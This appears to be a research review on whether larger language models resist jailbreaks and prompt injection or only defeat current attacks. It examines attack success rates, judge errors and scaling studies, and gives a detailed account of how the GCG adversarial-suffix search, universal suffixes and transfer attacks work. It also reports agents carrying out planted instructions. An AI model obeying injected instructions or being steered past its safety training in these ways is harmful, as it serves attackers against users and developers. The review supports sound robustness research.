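# Are larger language models more robust, or only harder to attack with current methods?

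## What an attack success rate can and cannot show

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and one token becomes the next piece of text. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A "larger" model has more parameters.

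A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of internet text. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the stages that usually follow: fine-tuning on sample answers of the desired kind, then reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers the model towards answers that people preferred in comparisons. Developers use these stages partly as safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as one for instructions to build a bomb.

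A jailbreak is an input a user writes to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants text in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel.

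To compare models, researchers run an attack on a list of forbidden requests and report the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the attack produces the forbidden behaviour, as scored by a stated judge. For several attacks, the rate falls as the target model grows. Larger models may have fewer weaknesses, or the attacks may only be worse at finding the weaknesses they have. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, raised both possibilities for safety-trained language models. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, had already asked whether image classifiers that had withstood attack were free of adversarial inputs or "simply robust to current attack methods".

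### What the attacker may change, see and spend

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what they may see and what resources they may use. Nobody can sensibly claim that a model is robust against everything, because an attacker who could rewrite its weights would not need a jailbreak. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that without a threat model, a claimed defence is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

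In the usual chatbot setting, the attacker can change only the user's message, but what the attacker can see varies more. A white-box attacker has access to the model's weights and gradients, which measure how the output would shift under a tiny change to the input. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box attackers into those who also receive the model's probabilities and those who receive only its text. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker, since black-box attackers have strictly less to work with, but a model that withstands every black-box attacker may still be vulnerable to a white-box one.

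The standard white-box attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which its inventors published in 2023. Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, explain it in plain language. GCG appends an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens, to a forbidden request, and then changes the suffix one token at a time so that the model becomes more likely to open its reply with a phrase of agreement. The quantity it tries to lower is the token-forcing loss, the negative log-probability that the model gives to a target answer of the attacker's choosing:

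loss = −log P(target answer | request + suffix)

An attack's budget is the amount of computation it uses, which researchers measure in search steps, queries to the model, or floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic operations of a computation. Nasr and colleagues give GCG's usual budget as 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to find a suffix of 20 tokens. Meta's Llama models, a common target, have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10^90 suffixes of that length. The search can test only a tiny fraction of them, so its success depends almost entirely on how well the gradients guide it.

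### How a judge scores success

Early studies counted an attack as successful if the reply did not open with a stock refusal phrase, so even a rambling non-answer counted as a success. Mu (2026) recounts in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that other researchers borrowed classifiers for toxic language, though a dangerous answer can be civil, and that most now have another language model grade the reply, sometimes against a rubric. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a rubric that scores how much useful information a reply gives about the forbidden request. The older evaluators greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked compared with this rubric and with human judgement. One reason was that the jailbreaks that got past safety training also tended to make the model less competent, so it complied but gave a poor answer.

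Recent studies disagree about how accurate the automatic judges are. Mu compared six evaluators with human labels on 400 replies and found 89.5% agreement for StrongREJECT's rubric and 88.3% for the classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automatic judges, including HarmBench's, on 6,642 human-labelled replies to attacks and found them only slightly better than chance. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of replies. The second study kept only replies that a first automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Still, these flagged replies are the ones counted in a reported success rate.

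For a comparison between models, uneven errors do more damage than large ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected score as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two systems each give way half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The expected scores are nonetheless 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of the successes and 16% of the failures on one system, but 90% and 30% on the other. The worry is a live one where size is concerned, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found replies from smaller models slightly harder to judge than those from larger ones.

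An attack success rate also depends on the number of attempts, because it usually counts a request as a success if any attempt got through. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% over 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues take the figure of 392 from a published comparison in which one method scored 89% by keeping the best of 392 replies, while GCG scored 31% with a single reply per request. Those two scores don't show which attack is stronger. In their own experiment, they gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model a list of supposedly harmful requests, repeating each one 50 times with no attack, at a setting that makes the output very random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests.

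### Three meanings of "robust"

Suppose the threat model fixes a set of allowed inputs, and call an input "working" if it really does produce the forbidden behaviour. To call a model robust can then mean any of the following:

- No working input exists in the allowed set.
- Working inputs exist but are rare, a tiny share of the set.
- Working inputs are costly to find, because even the best search open to the attacker needs a large budget.

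An attack cannot succeed if no working input exists. If working inputs exist but are rare, accidental failures are unlikely. In an example from Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, and ordinary users may never meet one. But an attacker does not choose inputs at random, and can easily reach a rare one if small changes to the input bring the attack steadily closer to success. Working inputs can also be fairly common but still hard to find if nothing guides the search towards them.

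Most practical security depends on how much work an attack takes. Any password can be guessed, but a strong one takes too many guesses to be practical. The work needed to attack a language model depends on the search method as well as the model, so a better method can suddenly reduce it even if the weights don't change. The work must also be large to offer much protection. Nasr and colleagues distinguish cryptographic hardness, where an attack would need more computing than current technology can deliver, from a defence that can be broken with a few days of work on graphics processors.

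Tests of deployed systems show how much these meanings can differ. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) records a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system the institute had tested. But between two systems released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. Both systems had working inputs, but the later one took some 40 times as long to break. The institute credits added layers of safeguards, such as separate monitoring models, for progress of this kind. The research organisation FAR.AI ranks systems by the cost of breaking them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reported breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks. This suggests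 that the last two are more expensive to break, but it doesn't show whether a working input exists for either.

### A toy example

If an attacker may add a suffix of exactly two tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 possible suffixes. Suppose exactly 100 of them work on each of two models.

In one model, getting the first token of a working suffix right lowers the loss a little, and getting the second right as well lowers it further. A greedy search can therefore try all 1,000 choices for the first position, keep the one with the lowest loss, and do the same for the second. It finds a working suffix in at most 2,000 tries.

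In the other model, every suffix that fails has the same loss, even if one of its tokens is right. The loss therefore gives the search no guidance, and the attacker does no better than guessing at random. Each guess works with probability 100/1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9999^2,000, or about 18%, in 2,000 guesses and about 99% in 50,000.

| Attack | Sloping loss | Flat loss |
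|---|---|---|
| Greedy search, 2,000 tries | 100% | about 18% |
| Random guessing, 2,000 tries | about 18% | about 18% |
| Random guessing, 50,000 tries | about 99% | about 99% |

The two models have the same number of working suffixes, but greedy search succeeds 100% of the time on the sloping model and 18% of the time on the flat one. A researcher who ran only greedy search might conclude that the flat model had far fewer weaknesses. Random guessing, a much cruder attack, shows that the two are equal, because its success depends only on how common the working suffixes are. Greedy search can even rank the models in the wrong order. If the sloping model had only one working suffix, greedy search would still find it every time, so that model would get the worse score despite having a hundredth as many weaknesses as the flat one.

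Uesato and colleagues call this problem obscurity to an attacker, and define it as the gap between a model's true risk under the worst allowed input and the risk measured with that attacker. Every request in the example has a working suffix, so the true success rate is 100% for both models. Obscurity to the greedy search is therefore zero for the sloping model and 82 percentage points for the flat one.

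The flat model is more robust in the limited sense that its attacker needs 10,000 guesses on average, at least five times what the greedy search needs on the other model. That advantage lasts until someone finds a different loss with a slope the search can follow.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

Anyone with access to a model can verify a successful attack by sending the input again and reading the reply, and later research cannot change the fact that it worked. Chouldechova and colleagues note that testers often attack models to find this kind of "existence proof" rather than to measure a rate. Robustness, by contrast, is a claim about every allowed input, most of which nobody will ever try. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call it a negative goal, since the defender has to show that no attack succeeds.

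How much a failed attack proves depends on how likely it was to find a working input if one existed. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a model is the flat one above or one with no working suffix at all. A failed run of 2,000 guesses raises the probability of "no working suffix" from 50% to only 55%, because the flat model would survive such a run 82% of the time. A failed run of 50,000 guesses raises it to more than 99%. These probabilities are easy to calculate because the toy case specifies the number of working suffixes. With a real model and a real attack, the chance that the attack would have found a working input is itself uncertain.

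Earlier work on image classifiers shows how a low attack success rate can mislead. Uesato and colleagues attacked several published defences with a method that doesn't use the model's gradients. It instead works out how to alter an image from the effect of small random changes to it. One defence, which cleaned up images before classifying them, had kept 75% accuracy under attack in its original evaluation but fell to 0% under the new attack. Such defences had often succeeded through gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless to the attacker but leaves the adversarial images in existence. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on attacked inputs, kept the 47% accuracy it had in its original evaluation. A low success rate under a weak attack can therefore reflect real robustness, but it isn't enough on its own to show it.

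### The argument in four premises

The step from "the attack succeeded less often on the larger model" to "the larger model is more robust" takes several things for granted. Set out in full, and assuming a judge that errs equally on both models, the argument needs these premises:

1. The search would have found a working input had there been one.
2. The budget was sufficient, and comparable across model sizes.
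3. The attack was made for this model.
4. The attacker was as able as those the model will meet.

The premise about search fails in the flat toy model. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) makes the general point that one attack's failure does not guarantee that a stronger attack would also fail. Researchers can check the premise with a known-solution test, in which they run the attack on problems that they know have a working input, so any failure is due to the attack.

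Whether attacks on a smaller and a larger model have comparable budgets depends on whether the budget is counted in steps or in compute. Each query to a larger model takes more FLOPs, so the same number of steps uses more compute. A fall in success on the larger model might appear under one way of counting and shrink under the other.

Many evaluations do not include an adaptive attack, which is one designed or tuned for the particular model or defence. They may instead use a transfer attack, in which the attacker optimises an input on one model and sends it unchanged to another, or a static attack set, which is a fixed list of previously collected inputs reused on every model. Published scores often rely on known methods. For example, the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) includes a test of whether refusals hold under "common adversarial techniques". A good result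 on that test is useful, but it is evidence only about those techniques.

Nasr and colleagues observe that human experts still routinely break models and defences that automated attacks have failed to break. An automated attack that stays the same while models improve may resemble real attackers less and less.

Not every conclusion needs all four premises. To show that no working input exists, the premise about search must hold in full, which is very hard to meet for real models. That premise can fail if the conclusion is only that working inputs are hard to find. If the test attacker was as able as the real ones, used as many resources and adapted the attack as they would, then its failure is evidence that they would struggle too, even if undiscovered working inputs exist. The success rate of a search that follows gradients is a poor guide to how rare working inputs are, because such a search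 does not sample inputs evenly.

The following sections begin with the fall in attack success itself and then test the premises in turn.

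## The observed fall in attack success with model size

### Models that differ in little but size

Pythia is a family of ten language models trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so they differ mainly in size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned each model into a classifier by replacing the layer that gives next-token probabilities with one that chooses between two labels. The classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters and no safety training. The team did the same with Qwen2.5, a newer family from Alibaba, at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

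The setting is artificial, but each label is either right or wrong, so nobody has to judge a reply. An attack counted as successful only if the model labelled the text correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, so errors the model already made did not raise the attack success rate. The main attack was GCG with a ten-token suffix.

On IMDB, where the model decides whether a film review is positive, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. The pattern was less clear on the other tasks. In spam detection, the attack succeeded more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against one less than a fiftieth that size. In WordLength, where the model says which of two words is longer, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers resisted attack somewhat better than smaller ones on film reviews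 and on picking the less harmful of two conversations, but not on spam detection.

Some of this irregularity is chance. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the project, describes Pythia models fine-tuned from several snapshots saved during the last 3% of pretraining. The choice of snapshot or random seed could affect robustness more than a doubling of model size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. Most comparisons of chat models have only one model at each size, so they cannot average out this variation.

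Attack success did fall steadily with model size in the one test that used safety-trained chat models, in which Howe and colleagues attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful requests from StrongREJECT. They tested each model only on requests it had refused beforehand, which were about 56% of the requests for the smallest model and 98% for the largest. The smallest model's rate therefore covers only the requests it was most ready to refuse, so the true gap between the models is probably wider than the measured one. Howe and colleagues attribute the trend to safety training, because larger models in their experiments needed fewer attacked examples to learn to resist.

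The searches against the classifiers were very short. On film reviews and spam, GCG ran for ten steps of 128 candidates, or 1,280 in all, compared with its usual 256,000. On WordLength it ran for two steps. Howe and colleagues chose these lengths so that the success rates would not all be 0% or 100%, which would hide differences between models. That is sensible for a comparison, but the results measure how quickly GCG succeeds against a model, and longer runs raised success at every size.

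### Three models from three families

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, reported a much steeper fall. They ran GCG on harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used list, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge the replies. The attack succeeded 62.6% of the time on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

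Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, "likely because their target loss landscapes are more complex", but they did not measure the landscapes. More complex landscapes would also explain why GCG's search fails. Working suffixes could be just as common on the 20B model as on smaller ones but harder for GCG to reach, as in the flat toy model.

The three models differ in more than size. They come from Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI, which each have their own training data and safety training. GPT-OSS-20B is also the only one of the three that writes out its reasoning before it answers. With one model from each company, the comparison cannot separate the effect of 20 billion parameters from the effect of OpenAI's training.

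This search was also short, trying 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, or 20,000 in total, about a thirteenth as many as GCG usually tries. Tan and colleagues kept it small to keep the experiments practical. If working suffixes take longer to find on the larger model, a short search exaggerates the gap in attack success. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) also found that larger models resisted suffix attacks while smaller ones remained vulnerable, but they too had limited compute.

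GCG's results vary widely even on the same model. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published success rates for GCG against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on AdvBench, which range from 23.7% to 88%. This 64-point spread is larger than the 59-point difference between Tan and colleagues' smallest and largest models.

The success rates also depend on the choice of requests. On a second list, which asked for harmful computer code, the rates were 66.1%, 63.4% and 12.3%, as judged by GPT-4o. The gap between the two smaller models shrank from 23 percentage points to 3, and the rate on the 20B model tripled.

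### Where size does not order the models

Comparing models within a family holds the developer constant. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) tested twelve models with 400 harmful requests wrapped in published jailbreak templates. Attack success fell steeply with model size in both the Qwen2.5 and Llama families. Across families, larger models were not always harder to attack. Attacks succeeded 25.4% of the time against Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 41.0% of the time against Mixtral-8x7B, which has 47 billion.

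Pal's comparison has its own confounds. The models below 8B ran locally in a compressed form, while the larger ones ran on hosted services with different sampling settings. The small Llama models were also from a later generation than the large one.

Other studies from late 2026 find a weaker effect or none. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that carry out long tasks by typing commands into a computer, with malicious instructions planted in the files and outputs they read. The larger model was safer within the Llama and Gemma families, but larger Qwen models were less safe. The smallest Qwen model (4B) had the lowest attack success rate, 10.4%, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that it is also from a newer generation. But the rate also rose between the 14B and 32B models, which are from the same generation.

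*Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tests seven open-weight models, from 8B to 120B parameters, on reading NOTAMs, the official notices that warn pilots of hazards. Attack success rates ranged from 52.9% to 63.9%, with overlapping margins of error. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks succeeded more often against the 14B Qwen2.5, the 9B Qwen3.5 and the 12B Gemma than against either the smaller or the larger models tested from the same series.

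| Study | Attack | Models | Success, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal | Jailbreak templates | Qwen2.5: 0.5B, 7B, 72B | 70.8%, 51.2%, 12.6% |
| Pal | Jailbreak templates | Llama 3.1 and 3.2: 1B, 3B, 70B | 65.6%, 53.8%, 17.4% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Prompt injection | Llama 3.1 and 3.2: 3B, 8B | 29.9%, 22.0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Prompt injection | Gemma 3: 12B, 27B | 18.7%, 13.8% |
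| Nguyen and colleagues | Prompt injection | Qwen2.5: 14B, 32B | 20.9%, 25.7% |
| *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* | Prompt injection | Llama 3.1 and 3.3: 8B, 70B | 63.9%, 63.2% |
| *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* | Prompt injection | GPT-OSS: 20B, 120B | 57.1%, 56.7% |

The steepest falls in attack success mostly start from models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Above 8B, the trend is weak or absent in these figures, except for Pal's drop between the 7B and 72B Qwen models.

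Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested five kinds of hand-written jailbreak on seven models with 3B to 14B parameters. The attacks succeeded more often on the 3B Llama (30.8%) than on two 8B Llamas (17.2% and 18.4%), but about half as often as on the 7B Mistral (62.0%). The rank correlation between size and attack success was −0.64, where −1 would mean that every larger model was safer. Because the p-value was 0.12, Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size does not significantly predict robustness.

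The lack of a significant correlation is compatible with either no effect of size or a fairly large one. With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about −0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test would miss all but a very strong trend.

The disagreement goes back some years. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families ranging from 7B to 70B parameters, but large differences between families. It concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size. The models it tested are now old, but the more recent prompt-injection results look much the same.

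### Safety training and model generation

An early Anthropic study suggests how size and safety training might work together. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers try to make models of 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters misbehave, without telling them which model they were talking to. Each size came in four versions: a plain language model, one with a prompt asking for harmless behaviour, one that generated 16 replies and kept the least harmful, and one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Only the last version became harder to attack as size increased, while the other three showed a flat trend.

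This fits what Howe and colleagues saw three years later, when size helped irregularly without safety training and steadily with it. In the 2022 study, however, the reinforcement learning used a second model to score replies for harmfulness, and Ganguli and colleagues matched its size to the model being trained. The 52B model therefore had a larger scoring model as well as more parameters, which complicates the result. Such a scoring model also measured attack success, so the training optimized for something close to the test.

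A safety-trained model may do well under attack because it refuses more requests to begin with. Pal also sent the 400 requests without a jailbreak. The smallest Qwen2.5 model complied with 11.8% and the largest with 1.8%, so a gap existed before any attack. Pal then compared the odds of success, p/(1 − p), with and without the jailbreak templates. The templates multiplied the odds by 18 on the smallest model and by 8 on the largest. Across all twelve models, the factor was between 6 and 18.

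The small model's compliance rate rose by 59 percentage points and the large model's by only 11, but the difference is modest on the odds scale. When Pal allowed for a judge that wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, the average difference between small and large models almost disappeared. So the larger models were safer mainly because they started from a lower compliance rate, not because they were much better at resisting the templates. Real attackers still succeed less often against the larger models, which is a benefit but does not amount to immunity to jailbreaks.

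Model generation is easy to confuse with size, because developers often release larger models later. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), an automated attack succeeded on average 19.0% of the time against the 9B Gemma 2. Against the 12B Gemma 3 it succeeded between 32.9% and 35.2% of the time over three runs, and against the 31B Gemma 4 between 7.5% and 14.8%. Attack success rose from the first model to the second and fell from the second to the third, although size increased both times. The models also differ in training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of size.

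Newer generations are not always more robust either. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares three recent Anthropic models on the two kinds of attack used against all of them. Attacks succeeded most often against the newest model, Fable 5.1, at 8.19%, compared with 2.72% for Fable 5.

### Whether the model can answer at all

A model may fail to produce something harmful because it refuses or because it can't. When Mazeika and colleagues asked for copyrighted text, attacks succeeded more often on the largest models, probably because smaller ones could not reproduce the text. For other requests, they counted a clear attempt as a success, even if the resulting code would not run, so that a model's lack of ability would not be mistaken for robustness. A judge that counts only useful answers as successes makes weak models look more robust.

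Ability matters more for agents, since a hijacked agent has to carry out the attacker's task. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5 and 8.4% on the smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as part of the job and carried them out along with the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, compared with 63.3% for GPT-5-Nano. Low ability doesn't guarantee safety, though. The 3B Llama completed only 17.5% of its tasks with no attack present, and attacks still succeeded on it 29.9% of the time.

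The lowest attack success rate among the 19 models, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from runs that a spending limit had cut short. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence of robustness.

When ability distorts a comparison, it usually makes larger models look less robust. It could therefore hide a real gain from size in the agent tests, but it is unlikely to explain the falls in attack success that Tan and colleagues or Pal report.

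### How errors in scoring change the trend

Scoring errors can instead exaggerate the fall, because judges that only look for refusal phrases count a small model's confused text as a success. Tan and colleagues scored their two smaller models both by phrase matching and with GPT-4o as the judge. Phrase matching gave attack success rates of 93.3% and 68.7%, each about 30 percentage points higher than the rate from GPT-4o's scoring.

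They gave no phrase-matching score for GPT-OSS-20B because its written reasoning rarely contains phrases like "I'm sorry". Phrase matching would have counted nearly all of its replies as successful attacks. The 20B model would then have appeared at least as vulnerable as the smallest one, and the downward trend would have disappeared.

Niloy and Rahaman's results contained a similar error. Their phrase-matching judge counted 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals as successful attacks because the refusals used curly apostrophes and the judge's phrase list contained only straight ones. This judge gave Llama-3.1-8B an attack success rate of 40.8%, the highest of the seven models, and Llama-3-8B a rate of 16.8%. The 49 refusals account for nearly 20 of the 24 points between the two models. A second judge, which assessed the content of the replies, gave them rates of 18.4% and 17.2% respectively.

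The models' ranking also depends on whether to count replies that the content judge labels only partly harmful, as the main results do. If only fully harmful replies count, the 14B Phi-4 moves from the third-lowest rate to the second-highest. That change depends on just seven replies out of 250, and Phi-4 was also the judge.

More careful evaluators can also rank models differently on safety. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight evaluators to the same GCG outputs from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. One annotator's labels gave attack success rates of 4.2% and 5.0%, no real difference. HarmBench's classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, partly because it missed many fake-news replies from Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Differences of a few percentage points between model sizes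 therefore mean little without a check against human labels.

Larger gaps are harder to attribute to judging errors. In Pal's study, the judge agreed less with a human checker on the models that were easiest to attack, and 31% of the smallest Qwen model's replies were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer. Pal therefore tried the harshest correction, which assumed that the judge had wrongly counted every such reply as a success. The small models other than Phi-3.5-mini still averaged about 40% attack success, against about 16% for the large ones. Phi-3.5-mini fell to 16.2%, level with a Llama model 18 times its size.

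## How GCG searches for a suffix, and how the search can fail

Even a perfect judge can only score the replies that an attack obtains, and GCG can miss working suffixes on a model of any size. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built GCG from parts similar to those used in earlier attacks, and they credit its success to how they combined these parts.

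### The target and the loss

The attacker first chooses a target, the wording the reply should open with. Zou and colleagues used an agreement that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". The attacker hopes that a model which has begun to agree will go on to answer. They did not target a complete harmful answer, because a request has many possible answers and another may be more likely under the model than the one the attacker wrote. Targeting only the word "Sure" could also fail, because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would make that word more likely too.

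The probability of the whole target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its negative logarithm is a sum. For a target with tokens t₁ to t_H, the token-forcing loss is

loss = −log P(t₁ | request + suffix) − log P(t₂ | request + suffix + t₁) − … − log P(t_H | request + suffix + t₁ … t_H−1)

Each term is computed as if the model had already written the earlier target tokens, whether or not it would have. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to begin its response with the target.

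### One step of the search

GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and changes one token per step. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^90 possible suffixes. Each step has 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible swaps, too many to run through the model one by one.

The gradient narrows them down. A program can represent a token as a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 numbers with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The model turns this list into an embedding, the set of numbers that stands for the token inside the network, by multiplying it by a table. The multiplication also works with fractions, so it is possible to calculate how the loss would change if a position held slightly less of its present token and slightly more of another. GCG extends that slope in a straight line to estimate the effect of a complete swap:

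loss after the swap ≈ current loss + gradient entry for the new token − gradient entry for the present token

A single backward pass, which is a calculation that runs from the loss back to the input, gives the estimates for all 640,000 swaps. GCG then proceeds as follows:

1. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient entries. This leaves 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps.
2. Draw 512 of these swaps at random.
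3. Run the model on each of the 512 resulting suffixes and compute the exact loss.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and begin the next step from there.

Repeating this for 500 steps uses up the usual budget of 256,000 queries.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's gradient with a prediction that takes less compute, but leaves the other steps unchanged. It emphasises that the gradient only builds the shortlist of swaps, while the exact loss determines which swap GCG chooses. A poor gradient therefore can't make GCG choose a bad swap over a better one in the same batch, though it can keep good swaps off the shortlist. Even if the best swap is on the shortlist, the batch has only about a 10% chance of including it.

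At most 20 swaps can turn any 20-token suffix into any other, so 500 steps are more than enough in principle to reach one that works. But it is hard to find a sequence of swaps in which each one beats the other candidates in its batch.

Details of the search can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. AutoPrompt, an older method, picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there, whereas GCG spreads its candidates over all 20 positions. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of evaluations and tried to make Llama 2 7B reproduce particular harmful strings exactly. AutoPrompt succeeded on 3% of the strings and GCG on 57%. Two other methods, PEZ and GBDA, succeeded on none. They also scored 0% on individual harmful requests, where GCG reached 56%, so a researcher using only PEZ and GBDA would have found no weakness in Llama 2.

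### One suffix for many requests

GCG can also look for a universal suffix, which works on many requests. It adds up the losses for all the requests, each with its own target, and picks the swap that lowers the total most. It caps the length of each request's gradient before adding the gradients. The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. This gave better results than optimising for every request from the start. The sum can also include losses from several models, if the models split text into tokens the same way. Zou and colleagues used this to make suffixes that also work on models not used in the search.

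When GCG searches for one suffix to use on 25 requests, it evaluates each candidate up to 25 times, so a full run takes up to 6.4 million evaluations. That is no more than 25 separate searches would take, and trying the suffix on new requests takes almost no additional compute.

On Llama 2 7B, one universal suffix worked on 88% of the 25 requests used to build it and on 84% of 100 new ones. Suffixes optimised for one request at a time worked on only 56% of a different set of 100 requests. The difference between the two sets is unlikely to explain a gap of 28 percentage points, so many of the one-at-a-time failures probably happened because the search missed a suffix that would have worked.

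### Swaps that the gradient misjudges

A gradient describes how the loss changes near the current input, but replacing a whole token is a large jump, so the straight-line estimate can be badly wrong for the new token.

*TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies another problem with the ranking. GCG's estimate for a swap multiplies the distance between the old and new embeddings by how well the move aligns with the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose one token is 10 units away with an alignment of 0.3, and another is 2 units away with an alignment of 0.9. GCG ranks the first higher, with a score of 3.0 against 1.8, although most of that move is perpendicular to the direction that lowers the loss. The straight-line estimate is also less reliable for the more distant token.

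Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how well GCG's gradient ranks token swaps. They used GCG to find text that strongly activates particular internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, rather than to jailbreak it. At points along earlier GCG runs, they generated 64 swaps from the gradient's shortlist and another 64 from tokens to which the model assigned high probability. Among the shortlisted swaps, a top-ranked token was hardly more likely to help than one much further down. But the largest improvements did cluster near the top, which may be why GCG works as well as it does.

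The gradient also ranked many of the helpful swaps from the second group poorly. The tokens at the very bottom of its ranking were mostly punctuation and formatting. These errors may differ in size for jailbreaks, because forcing a reply is a different goal from activating a feature. But GCG calculates the ranking the same way for both.

### Local minima

Because GCG changes one token at a time, it can get stuck when progress needs two changes at once. Suppose a suffix contains tokens A and B and has a loss of 3.0. Replacing A with C raises the loss to 3.2, and replacing B with D raises it to 3.4, but making both changes lowers it to 0.5. The current suffix is then a local minimum, better than its neighbours but much worse than the one with both changes. Checking every pair of changes would take about 195 billion evaluations per step.

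In the original algorithm, the best candidate in each batch replaces the current suffix even if that raises the loss, so the search can sometimes escape a shallow local minimum. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) describes GCG as continuing from the lowest-loss suffix found so far, which would prevent this. Implementations that differ in this way can get different results from the same model.

Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two fixed starting prompts to see how much the results depend on chance. Runs from the same prompt differed only in their random draws, yet the gap between the best and worst results was typically 20% of the strongest activation found in ordinary text. Starting from model-generated text gave a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases.

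Searches without gradients can fail in a similar way. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) used random search on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, with 1,000 iterations per suffix. Suffixes much longer than 25 tokens ended up with a worse loss on average, even though the best achievable loss should improve with length because the attacker has more tokens to vary. The extra tokens made good suffixes harder to find within the same number of iterations.

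### Strings that change when the model reads them

GCG edits a list of tokens, but a deployed chatbot receives text and splits it into tokens itself. If the search puts "under" next to "stand", the chatbot may encode them as the single token "understand", so the model receives a different input from the one GCG optimised.

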